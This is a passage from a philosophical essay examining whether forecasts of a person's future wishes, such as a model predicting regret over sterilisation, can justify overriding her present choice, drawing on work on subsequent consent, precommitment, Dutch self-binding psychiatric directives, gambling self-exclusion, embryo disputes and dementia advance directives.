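Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because its recommendations depend on weights that it barely constrains. Burri imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction from Fernando's. She now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. Weighting by closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could at least as reasonably give her retired self more weight because that self has morally better values, and Pettigrew's theory allows this too.

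Pettigrew anticipates the complaint in his book. He does not claim to have listed every relevant consideration, and he points out that decision theorists usually take a person's utilities as given rather than telling the person what to value. Burri accepts that no work in decision theory could do much better. This is a fair defence of the theory if Ana uses it to deliberate, because she can choose weights she is prepared to stand by. The defence does not help a hospital that wants to use the formula to refuse her, because the hospital would have to choose the weights for her and explain why its choice should prevail.

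It is also hard to put the selves' utilities on one scale. A standard way to measure how much Ana values something is by the risks she would take to get it. If the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 10, she values something at 8 if she finds it exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. But this only compares her valuations at one age with one another. It does not show that 9 means the same to her at 40 as it does at 28. If the regretful self's figures should be 0 and 18, the weight at which the operation loses, given a 60% chance of regret, drops from 0.68 to 0.47, so the operation would lose at equal weights instead of winning.

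To put both selves' values on one scale, Pettigrew proposes that people compare how much their value for an outcome has changed over time with the gap between their values for two outcomes at a single time. Ana at 40 might say that her enthusiasm for being sterilised has fallen by a little more than the gap she once felt between having the operation and not having it, which on the figures above is a fall of 10 against a gap of 8. Two suitable judgements that a change and a gap are exactly equal are enough to fix the common scale. Pettigrew rejects the simpler method of giving each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, because a man could then raise the value he placed on a lemon ice cream by imagining worse and worse tortures.

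Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, replies that this asks too much of real people, especially when the other self is decades away. The objection is particularly serious for Ana because she will be better placed to make the comparison at 40 than she is at 28. To decide now, she would also need a forecast of her later judgement, which a model that predicts only whether she will want a reversal does not provide.

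There are also later values that nobody should want to satisfy. If someone foresees that they will come to approve of the oppression around them, it would be perverse to defer to that approval now. Pettigrew suggests giving such a self no weight, and giving less weight to selves whose values are merely very different from the present self's. This is sensible, but it requires a moral judgement about the later values that neither the forecast nor the weighting formula can supply. It also gives Ana no reason to dismiss her regretful self, because there is nothing repugnant about wanting a child.

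### Weight without a vote

Even if everyone agreed to give Ana's later self a weight of 0.7, that agreement alone would not entitle anyone to stop the operation. In Pettigrew's corporation, the chief executive should consider the other members' interests, but no other member can approve or block a decision while she is in office. On this theory, if Ana ignores her later self, she has still made the decision, though she has made it badly.

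Pettigrew (2021) leaves the question of authority open in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. He asks whether autonomy, which he describes as self-authorship, belongs to a whole person or to each of her successive selves. If it belongs to the person, she may be exercising it when she closes off options she will later want, because she is deciding the course of her own life. If it belongs to each self, closing off those options makes a later self less autonomous. He also asks, without answering, which kind of autonomy should take precedence if both matter.

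Neither possibility clearly supports a veto. If Ana's whole life is the unit, a hospital that overrules her interferes with the person living it. If each self is a unit, the operation may limit the woman of 40, but refusing it limits the woman of 28, who exists now and is objecting. The second possibility does at least make the older woman's loss of options a loss of autonomy rather than just a disappointment, which gives Ana a weightier reason to be careful. A defender of the later self needs a further argument to show that this reason gives somebody else the power to overrule her.

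### Approval after the event

The most direct argument that the later self has a claim on the decision appeals to subsequent consent. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents' authority over their children is limited by what the children will later accept, which he called "future-oriented consent". Parents who make a child go to school are in effect betting that the child will come to see that they were right. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) extended the idea beyond parents and children into a general theory. Carter treats consent as a way of giving up a right against interference, and holds that a person can do this by approving afterward as well as by agreeing beforehand.

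If that is correct, a surgeon who operated despite Ana's refusal, relying on the 95% forecast, could claim to be acting on consent she had not yet given.

Most philosophers had given up on subsequent consent, meaning consent given after the act, by the time Chwang (2009) defended it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Chwang tries to show that each objection to it applies equally to consent given beforehand. If an objection doesn't refute ordinary consent, it shouldn't refute subsequent consent either.

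Chwang begins by distinguishing consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. Conversely, you can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant when you would rather go to your own. For Chwang, the attitude that matters is "not minding", which means giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. You can have this attitude before or after the event.

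This makes the theory more coherent but makes forecasts of regret or gladness much less useful to it. Even if Ana is 95% likely to be glad of an operation, she may be less likely to give up her complaint against the surgeon who forced it on her, since she could be delighted with the result and still sue. And if she has the sterilisation she wants and regrets it at 40, she may have no complaint against the surgeon, because she requested the operation.

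Another objection is that the later consent may never arrive. A patient might die the day after the operation, before she can approve it. Chwang replies that ordinary consent can go wrong in the same way, as when somebody tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. Neither surgeon had consent if we judge by the facts, but both acted permissibly if we judge by what they could reasonably expect, and "what gives the moral authority is rather the justified expectation of consent".

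On that second reading, a sufficiently good forecast would give a surgeon all the authority he needed. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. We excuse the tricked surgeon because he believed his patient had agreed and was trying to respect her decision. Ana's surgeon knows that she has refused, and he would be overriding her refusal on the basis of evidence about a different decision, twelve years later.

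Critics also point out that the theory seems to reward brainwashing, since a scientist could do whatever he liked to people and then make them approve. Chwang answers that a victim's opinion before the brainwashing should count for more than her opinion after it, and that her approval has no force if it was produced by bypassing her ability to reason. The same is true of ordinary consent, since nobody thinks a brainwashed patient has validly agreed to surgery. Chwang admits that a full theory would have to say which causes of approval are legitimate. Children are the hard case, because even a normal upbringing instils the values by which they later approve of it.

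Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* gives an example, drawing on work by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child, though he is firmly against it. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and says he is happy about it. His approval does not seem to make the manipulation acceptable. Yet it came from months of caring for a child, which is an ordinary way for a person's values to change. To exclude his approval, the view may therefore need more than a rule against counting approval that bypasses reason.

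People can also change their minds more than once. Ana might resent an operation when she is 35, accept it at 40 and resent it again at 50. Chwang notes that patients also waver before operations, and that following the latest view is not always right, since a patient may have been sober yesterday and drunk today. Joel Feinberg suggested following the decision a person makes when she is acting most voluntarily, and perhaps the earlier one if there is a tie. Ana at 28 is informed, calm and competent, so on Feinberg's rule her decision would stand unless her later one were more voluntary.

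The case most damaging to the theory is that of a man who has sex with unwilling women because he justifiably expects that they will not mind afterwards. Chwang's main reply is that sexual relations need special rules, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs earlier or later agreement. That fits most people's judgement, but it is hard to see why the rules should apply only to sex. Surgery on a conscious, refusing patient also invades her body, and Sun's argument about Jessica on the cliff gives the same priority to a present refusal. So even if subsequent consent can excuse a student who quotes an unpublished paper without asking, as in one of Chwang's examples, it probably cannot permit an operation on Ana.

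Chwang uses Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, which is a better case for the theory because the man will almost certainly not mind having been held back. But his present wish to stay out of the river already justifies holding him back, and his later approval is mainly evidence of that wish.

### The right to an open future

Nearly everyone accepts that an irreversible act can be blocked by the interests of the adult a child will become. Suppose Ana's parents had asked a surgeon to sterilise her when she was a healthy eight-year-old. Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future, which covers choices that they cannot yet make but will be entitled to make as adults. Parents can violate this right by closing off an important option before the child is old enough to use it. The surgeon should refuse, and he does not need a forecast to decide that. Even if a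 model gave a 99% chance that Ana would never want children, the choice should be hers.

Feinberg resisted extending this protection from the adult a child will become to the older person an adult will become. Viganò quotes his view that an adult's present autonomy "takes precedence even over his probable future good". The child's options stay open so that a competent adult can eventually choose among them, and at 28 Ana is that adult. If she had to preserve her fertility for herself at 40, then at 40 she would presumably have to preserve her options for herself at 52. The same duty would recur at every age, and she would never be free to make an irreversible choice.

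Viganò nevertheless defends a version of the right to an open future for adults, and calls it the right to an open present because the later self's life will be present to her when she lives it. Viganò argues that a later self resembles a child in that somebody else's decisions shape her life, and she cannot defend her interests when those decisions are made. On this argument, the later self has rights even before she exists. For example, someone who injects you with a virus that will kill you in fifteen years violates your later self's right to life on the day of the injection.

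To avoid the regress, Viganò limits the right to protecting the conditions a person needs to pursue any set of principles, such as health, an adequate education, an income and basic freedoms. The present self must preserve these conditions, but she need not keep every option open, and she has an equal right to pursue her own principles in the meantime. A young athlete may therefore devote herself to her sport, provided she also gets enough schooling to do something else later. Unlike Parfit and Pettigrew, Viganò does not reduce this protection as the later self becomes more distant. Other moral considerations can still outweigh it, and Viganò gives the example of someone who wants to end the pain of a terminal illness.

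Fertility may or may not belong on the protected list. People can pursue many kinds of life without being able to conceive, so fertility does not seem to be a condition for pursuing any principles whatever. Viganò suggests Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which includes reproductive choice, as a possible guide. The woman of 40 could appeal to this list if she wanted a child, but Ana can also appeal to it at 28, because she is trying to exercise that choice.

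Viganò's principles are also addressed to the person making the decision. They set out what Ana owes her later self, and she cannot simply waive that duty, because her later self is not yet there to release her from it. If the sterilisation breached the duty, Ana would be doing wrong. But people are often free to do wrong in matters that are mainly their own, so a hospital that wanted to enforce the duty would still have to show that the sterilisation is not such a matter.

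## Precommitment: binding a later self whose wishes are foreseen

A hospital that refuses Ana because of the model's 20% forecast uses a prediction of her wishes against her. People also make such predictions about themselves and restrict their own later options because they expect to want something different then, which is called precommitment. For example, a gambler who expects on Monday that he will want to bet on Saturday may ask a casino to turn him away. Supporters of a forecast veto can cite precommitment as proof that a prediction of someone's preferences can rightly stop them from acting.

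Ana's operation isn't precommitment just because it may frustrate a wish she has at 40. She would be precommitting if that were part of its purpose, for example because she expects a future partner to talk her into having a child and wants to make sure he can't.

### Wanting one thing now and another later

The economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal account of the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56). People usually value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Strotz showed that someone who discounts benefits this way will generally keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day of waiting reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion.

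Suppose a woman can have £100 on one day or £120 the day after. If each day's delay takes 1% off a sum's value, she prefers the £120 however far off the two days are, because 99% of £120 is more than £100. Suppose instead that she divides each sum by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Thirty days before the first payment, the £100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the £120 is worth 120/32, or 3.75, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the first day arrives, the £100 is worth 100 and the £120 is worth only 60, so she takes the £100. She has learned nothing new and could have predicted the switch exactly.

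Strotz thought that such a person could fail to notice the pattern and keep abandoning her plans, or she could precommit, or she could choose the best plan among those she would actually follow. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments, though he could have taken it in nine and earned some interest.

A good forecast of a later preference doesn't show whether to satisfy that preference or defeat it. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes two travellers who each know they will want to watch a film that night. One therefore books a hotel room with a television, and the other asks for a room without one. They choose differently because they now judge the foreseen wish differently, and a better forecast would not show either of them how to judge it.

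### Which self to side with

If somebody asks others to block his later wishes and then begs them to stop, they have to decide which request to honour. In Schelling's main example, from a film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but still pleads with them not to burn him.

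Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he came to doubt that his thanks would prove anything. A man who is not about to be burned can easily be brave about burning, and the man who gives thanks is no longer in pain. Schelling tentatively concluded that he could no more weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it makes possible within one person than between two people. This is more pessimistic than Pettigrew's view, because Pettigrew's weighted average depends on such comparisons. Bystanders still have to act, and Schelling describes this as taking sides.

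It is sometimes easy to choose between a person's conflicting selves. Few people would obey a drowsy man who is freezing to death in the woods and wants to be left alone. But Schelling warns that those who judge such cases are not impartial. When he writes about people who won't get out of bed, he is always awake himself, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". He also imagines a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. It may be a mistake to ask which is the real patient. Both may be, and then the question is how to treat them fairly.

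Schelling wrote that American courts mostly declined to help people bind themselves. A man could not bind a health farm to keep him there once he asked to leave, or write a will that he could never change. Courts enforce promises to other people, but a promise to oneself has no other party who could insist on it. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, but he was wary of filling it. The wrong self might act first and bind the better one. A smoker who had made it impossible to smoke might learn that he was dying of something else and had little reason left to abstain. Others might press people to bind themselves "voluntarily", as when a Los Angeles judge offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. Schelling ended by recommending cautious experiments.

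The philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the word "precommitment", was more confident about how to choose between selves. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Homer's hero, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he asks for release. Ulysses is rational enough to know that he needs the ropes, though a perfectly rational man would not. According to Schelling, Elster proposed that there is reason to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, since typically only that self arranges to constrain the other, which thinks only of the present episode.

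Favoring the self who plans works for Ulysses, but it would not help with Ana. If she wants a child at 40, she will be planning the next twenty years, just as she is now. For the rarer cases in which both selves plan, Schelling imagined each hiring a lawyer to negotiate for it, since the two can never meet.

Elster first treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, as Ulysses did, but *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) argues that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. The same concern applies to individuals if later selves are anything like other people. Precommitment seems harmless because the person restricts only herself, but that justification weakens the more separate her later self is.

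### The nobleman and the slave

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a much harder case than a gambler's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that the man she is talking to is no longer him. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

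A promise normally lapses when the person who received it releases the one who made it. If the wife made her promise to the man she has been married to all along, he can release her. Parfit thinks she may instead believe that she made it to the young man, who no longer exists and so can never release her.

This would explain why she should refuse, but if the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man was giving away another person's inheritance. To defend the document, the wife has to treat the two as one person when the young man gives the estate away and as two people when the older man asks for it back. She could avoid this by saying that the young man's ideals were better, but then she is relying on a moral judgement about the land that she could have made without any promise.

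In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man who sells himself into slavery, giving up every later choice at once. Mill argues that nobody should enforce the contract. His reason is that we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and this choice ends that liberty. The argument would apply even to someone who was certain to be a contented slave, so it does not rest on a forecast of regret.

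In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill gave a more general reason for distrusting such commitments. He argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests because they judge from experience. Someone who decides irrevocably what will be best for her in the distant future lacks the relevant experience, and cannot reverse the decision once she has it.

Mill's argument counts less clearly against sterilising Ana than against the contracts he was discussing, which last for ever or for very long periods. Both parties can carry on with a contract if they like even when a court declines to enforce it, but Ana goes without the operation if a hospital refuses to sterilise her. His argument is still a challenge to anyone who relies on their own forecast, because the nobleman at 25 has as little experience of being 50 as Ana has of being 40.

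### How a person can be bound by herself

An older puzzle is whether people can bind themselves at all. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, quotes Kant's argument that if the person who imposes an obligation is also the person under it, she can always release herself, so she was never bound. Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again, but who realises on reaching the table that the resolution is now only a memory and that nothing is stopping him.

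Ferrero distinguishes three ways a decision made today can affect what a person does tomorrow, with the example of a lecturer who wants to spill ink during a talk on intentional action. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk into the inkpot, but then she will not be acting at all. She could precommit by hiring someone to kill her if she does not spill the ink. She would then choose to spill it, but for a reason unrelated to the lecture. Or she could simply decide to spill it, and do so tomorrow because she still thinks it is a good way to make her point.

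A precommitment avoids the puzzle about simple decisions because the person cannot release herself from it at will. An alcoholic who has taken disulfiram, a drug that makes drinkers ill, cannot cancel its effects by changing his mind, and a saver who decides to empty her retirement account early still owes the withdrawal penalty. Ferrero calls such devices manipulative because they get the later person to comply whether or not she still sees any merit in the plan.

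Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes when a past decision deserves to be followed for its own sake. Deciding in advance saves a person from thinking everything through again, but she is justified in acting on the decision without reopening the question only if she has good grounds to believe she would reach the same conclusion.

On this account, a person's decision loses its claim on her if she forecasts that she will change her mind. The nobleman's resolution no longer binds him once he can tell that he would now decide otherwise, and only the document and his wife's promise still constrain him. So when people want to precommit, their earlier decision has no authority of this kind over them later. Anyone who enforces the constraint needs another justification, such as the later person's incapacity or the interests of other people.

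### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

A self-binding directive requests psychiatric treatment even if the person later refuses it. The usual justification is that the person will lack capacity when they refuse. The Netherlands has regulated these directives since 2008 and is one of very few countries to do so. Suppose Marit, who lives in Utrecht, has bipolar disorder. When she is manic, she gives away money, stops sleeping and refuses to go to hospital. When she recovers, she wishes someone had admitted her sooner.

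The version of the Dutch Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, lets Marit make a directive if she is at least 16 and able to judge her own interests in the matter. She and the clinician responsible for her care write it together. It must describe the circumstances in which she is to receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what that care may include, how long it may last and when it must stop. It must also state how long the directive is valid and name the relatives to contact. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she is able to judge her interests. Marit, her clinician and the medical director then sign, and the public prosecutor receives a copy.

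If the circumstances arise and Marit refuses treatment, her clinicians cannot act on the document alone. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, explain that a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge who authorises compulsory care must find that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm to herself or others. The care must also be likely to work, proportionate and a last resort. Marit's directive therefore shows the judge what she wanted, but it doesn't oblige the judge to order the treatment.

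Marit can withdraw the directive only by going through the same steps she took to make it. In a manic episode, she would need an independent expert to certify that she could judge her interests, and if none would, her directive would stand. The Dutch rules thus deal with Kant's puzzle by letting Marit release herself, but not just by saying so. In Germany, Gloeckler and colleagues report, people can use a directive to refuse psychiatric treatment, even treatment that would help them, and can revoke it without any formalities. The difference makes sense, because a German patient who revokes a refusal is letting doctors treat her, while Marit would be stopping them from treating her.

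So far, few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one, according to the interview study *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The steps also take time, and Marit could give away a great deal of money before a judge decides. A draft bill on Internetconsultatie.nl, *wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg, de Wet zorg en dwang*, would let clinicians begin temporary treatment once the prosecutor had applied to the court, provided that the circumstances in the directive were present and the ordinary criteria for compulsory care were met.

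England and Wales have no equivalent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, Marit could make a binding advance refusal of treatment, but not a binding request for it. If she wrote that she wanted doctors to admit her over her objections, they could consider this, but they could detain her only on the grounds in the Mental Health Act 1983, which concern mental disorder and risk. The Mental Health Act 2025, which is coming into force in stages, requires health bodies to offer people help with "advance choice documents" and gives the wishes recorded in them more weight, but it still doesn't allow patients to authorise their own future detention.

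### What patients think, and what a trial found

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether it was a good idea to let people state in advance that their care plan should be followed even if they reject it once they are ill. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77%) said yes, 120 were undecided and 90 said no.

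The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 participants gave. Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Of the 65 opponents, 33 raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 26 said that their thinking when ill can be valid. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state and expected no psychiatrist to believe this.

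These answers are better evidence about Marit than any philosopher's intuition, since about a third of those who gave reasons had experienced compulsory detention. But they are not a reliable estimate of how many patients would sign a directive, because the response rate, including carers, was only 5.6%. The question also began by saying that some people think the statement is a good idea, and it did not mention force or detention. Schelling's problem of the unrepresented self applies too, because few people fill in questionnaires about their care plans during a manic episode.

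Most respondents on each side assumed that doctors would use a directive only once the patient had lost the ability to decide. Some scholars have proposed directives that would apply even while the patient could still decide, but the survey offers little support for them. On the strict view of consent, following such a directive would be no better than treating Ana over her objection.

There is trial evidence for ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which record what patients want without binding them. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022), Tinland, Loubière and colleagues studied 394 adults in three French cities. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been hospitalized involuntarily in the previous year. The researchers randomly selected 196 of them to be offered help from a peer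 worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness, in writing a directive. The other 198 received their usual care and information about directives.

Over the next twelve months, 27.0% of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the second, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22). The proportions with any admission, voluntary or compulsory, were 35.7% and 39.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 107 people in the first group completed a directive and only 29 used one in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from talking to a peer worker.

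The trial cannot show whether self-binding directives work, and its main measure is poorly suited to judging them. Tinland and colleagues recorded a bad result for each person who had a compulsory admission. If Marit's directive led a hospital to admit her in the first week of an episode, as she had asked, her admission would count as a failure by the same measure.

### Gamblers, gun buyers and savers

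In 1982 Schelling imagined people enforcing a ban on themselves by sending their pictures to casinos. Self-exclusion schemes now do something close to this, and similar arrangements exist for firearms and savings.

| Scheme | What the person gives up | How they can get out |
|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP, Great Britain | Betting with licensed online companies | Only after the period they chose: six months, one year or five years |
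| Voluntary firearm waiver, Washington State | Buying a gun | By revoking it, once seven days have passed since they signed |
| "Do not sell" list, Virginia | Buying a gun | By asking to leave, which takes effect after 21 days |
| Commitment savings account, Philippines | Withdrawing their own money | By reaching a date or sum they chose, or in an emergency |

The length of the restriction depends partly on what people are trying to prevent. The gun schemes are mainly for people who fear a suicidal crisis, which may pass in hours or days. Virginia's delay protects them better than Washington's because it begins when the person asks to buy again. Someone in Washington who signed a year ago can revoke the waiver during the crisis. Missouri's casino exclusion originally lasted for life, but the state later began letting people apply to leave after five years.

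None of these schemes requires anyone to show that the later person has lost capacity. A man whom GAMSTOP blocks on Saturday night may be sober, well informed and competent. He cannot get out of the ban, yet few people think it wrongs him in the way that forced treatment would, probably because enforcing it only means refusing his business. Marit's doctors have to restrain and medicate her, and lawmakers require much more justification before they permit that.

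The savings accounts have the best experimental evidence. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin had a Philippine bank offer one to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all clients offered one than in a control group.

In a later Philippine experiment, reported in the economist Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for defaulting. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted. John's preferred explanation is that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. On this account, they foresaw that they would be tempted to stop saving but underestimated the penalty they would need to resist.

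### Embryo agreements

Couples who freeze embryos during fertility treatment usually sign an agreement about what will happen to the embryos if they separate. Courts normally enforce a promise made to another person, but some American courts refuse to enforce these agreements against a partner who has changed his or her mind.

In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), a couple had signed forms that gave their frozen embryos to the wife if they separated. When they divorced, she wanted to use the embryos and he objected. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce the forms because doing so would have made him a parent against his will. The Iowa Supreme Court set out a general rule in *In re Marriage of Witten* (2003), where Tamera Witten wanted to use seventeen embryos that she and her husband had stored, and he would not agree. The court held that agreements about stored embryos are valid, but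 that either partner may change their mind until the embryos are used or destroyed. If the two disagree, the embryos stay frozen. Lawyers call this rule contemporaneous mutual consent because both people must agree at the time of the act.

Other courts take the opposite view. In *Kass v. Kass* (1998), New York's highest court held a divorced couple to their agreement to donate their embryos to research, reasoning that people should be able to settle such matters in advance and rely on the result. Keeping embryos frozen, as the Iowa rule does, also disadvantages a woman who may have no other chance of having a genetic child.

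A Dutch judge may hold Marit to the earlier wishes in her directive when a mental disorder has put her in danger. The husband in Massachusetts, by contrast, was healthy and competent, and had changed his mind about becoming a father as his life changed. Ana might change hers in the same way at 40. But the courts protected a refusal he had actually made, about an act that had not yet happened. They did not have to predict it years ahead, and their rule gives no power to a refusal that Ana has not made.

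### Adopting a forecast and being subject to one

The gambler, the saver and Marit each adopted a forecast of their own wishes. They looked at it, accepted it and asked someone to act on it. If a hospital refused Ana, she would be subject to a forecast, because the hospital would be using it to restrict her even though she had considered it and decided to go ahead.

We can test whether adoption matters by removing it and leaving everything else the same. Suppose a betting company's model predicts with 95% accuracy which customers will wish the company had shut them out. GAMSTOP does not block a man because he scores high on such a model; he has to sign up. The company might close his account anyway, and a regulator might require it to, but they would have to justify this by the harm gambling does him and could not say he had asked for it.

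Another man signs up to GAMSTOP after one bad weekend, convinced that he will never control himself again, though within a month he could bet moderately without difficulty. GAMSTOP still blocks him for the full period, and nobody checks whether his prediction was accurate. In these schemes, an accurate forecast is neither sufficient nor necessary for restricting someone.

Ordinary compulsory psychiatric care is only an apparent exception. Doctors and judges detain people who never agreed to it, partly based on predictions, but those predictions are about harm arising from a mental disorder, and a statute gives the officials power to act on them. A patient's likely gratitude is not among the grounds. Schelling's Ahab is a harder case because he made no request in advance, yet many people think the sailors were right to hold him down. That judgment could rest on his predicted thanks, but it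 could equally rest on the fact that he would otherwise die and was too terrified to act on his own wish to live.

Adoption provides a reason to enforce a restriction, but in most of these cases it is not enough without something else, such as the later person's incapacity, a short time limit, or the fact that enforcement only means withholding a service. The man who sells himself into slavery adopts his future completely, and Mill would still not hold him to it. The nobleman's wife may reasonably wonder whether a man of 25 was entitled to overrule a competent man of 50.

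Like an advance directive, precommitment gives an earlier decision power over a later wish, whereas a veto on Ana's operation would do the reverse. But Ana could still choose to act on the 20% forecast herself, by asking her gynaecologist not to operate for six months, whatever she says in the meantime. If she came back after one month, competent and impatient, the gynaecologist would face a dilemma. Making her wait would only withhold a service, as the casino does, but a judge who favoured the Iowa rule might say that her present wish should prevail. Still, she would have chosen the wait herself, which would not be true if a hospital had imposed it.

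## Advance directives: whether an earlier decision outranks present wishes

When Marit recovers from a manic episode, she can tell her doctors whether they were right to follow her directive. A patient with dementia will not recover, so nobody will learn what she would have thought of her treatment if her mind had been clear. Many advance directives cause no conflict because, by the time they apply, the patient is unconscious or has no view. The philosophical dispute is about patients who are awake and seem to want the opposite of what they wrote.

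### The contented patient

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described in *JAMA* his visits to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She told him she was enjoying a mystery novel, though her place in it jumped from day to day, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known".

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, years earlier and fully competent, had asked doctors in writing not to treat any life-threatening illness she caught once she had Alzheimer's, or even to kill her. Suppose she then gets pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably cure it and give her more years to enjoy novels and sandwiches, but Dworkin argued that treating her would violate her autonomy.

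Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in things they do because they enjoy the experience, such as eating well or watching a match. They have critical interests in whatever they believe makes their lives good as a whole, such as being close to their children, and they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about these things. Margo's pleasures serve her experiential interests. Her directive expresses a critical interest, perhaps in not ending her life dependent on others and unable to recognise her family. She can no longer understand that interest, but he thinks she still has it. This is somewhat plausible, since most people would say that a man whose wife deceived him for forty years had a worse life than he believed, even if he died happy.

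The other half of the argument concerns why we let people decide for themselves. If the only reason were that people usually know what is best for them, neither the present Margo, who cannot reason about her situation, nor the earlier Margo, who had never been in it, would have a strong claim. Dworkin rejects this explanation because we also respect choices that people themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. He thinks autonomy protects the ability to shape a life according to one's own character and convictions. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wishes do not exercise it, and her directive was the last decision that did. Dworkin calls this continuing authority of earlier competent decisions precedent autonomy.

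A later competent decision overrides precedent autonomy. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions and then, still competent, begs for one. His doctors should give it to him. But suppose he begs while deranged, and his doctors are confident that he would recover his reason after the transfusion and be horrified at what they had done. Dworkin thinks giving him the transfusion would violate his autonomy.

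The doctors in that case would be following a decision the Witness had already made, and they rely on a forecast only to confirm that he has not abandoned it. The case would not help a hospital that wanted to refuse Ana her sterilisation, because she has signed nothing against the operation.

Dworkin allowed that doctors might find it unforgivable to let Margo die by withholding treatment, since she plainly enjoys her life, but he thought that if they treated her, they should admit that they were overriding her autonomy.

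Some critics think a directive like Margo's is just a forecast, and probably a bad one. The Canadian Press' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026) quotes the Montreal geriatric physician Catherine Ferrier, who compares an advance request for medical assistance in dying (MAID, the Canadian term for euthanasia and assisted suicide) to signing a prediction that "it will be so bad that I would prefer to be dead". The comparison fits some requests. But Margo may have expected to be cheerful with dementia and been appalled by that prospect, in which case she made no error about how she would feel.

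### Dresser's reply

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She objected that the woman with pneumonia is the one who will die, and that nothing she can now understand or care about would make up for her death. What Dworkin calls critical interests matter a great deal to people who think of their lives as stories that ought to end well, but Dresser doubted that everyone thinks this way. Many people take life more or less as it comes, and if they fill in a directive, they may be thinking mainly about pain.

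She also doubted that people know enough when they sign an advance directive. Patients can't validly consent to an operation until a doctor has explained it, but the law generally lets people refuse future treatment without talking to anyone about what dementia is like. A competent patient who expects to hate life in a wheelchair can find that she doesn't and change her mind. Margo has had the equivalent experience with dementia, but she can no longer use it to revise her directive.

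Better preparation could meet this second objection. Suppose that, before signing, Margo had spent time with people who had Alzheimer's and had seen a reliable forecast giving her an 80% chance of being contented with the disease. If she signed anyway, nobody could say that she had failed to imagine being happy with it. The forecast would have given her directive more authority, even though it predicted that she would one day be glad to be alive. Dresser's first objection would remain, because Margo would lose just as much by dying of pneumonia, however well informed she had been at 50.

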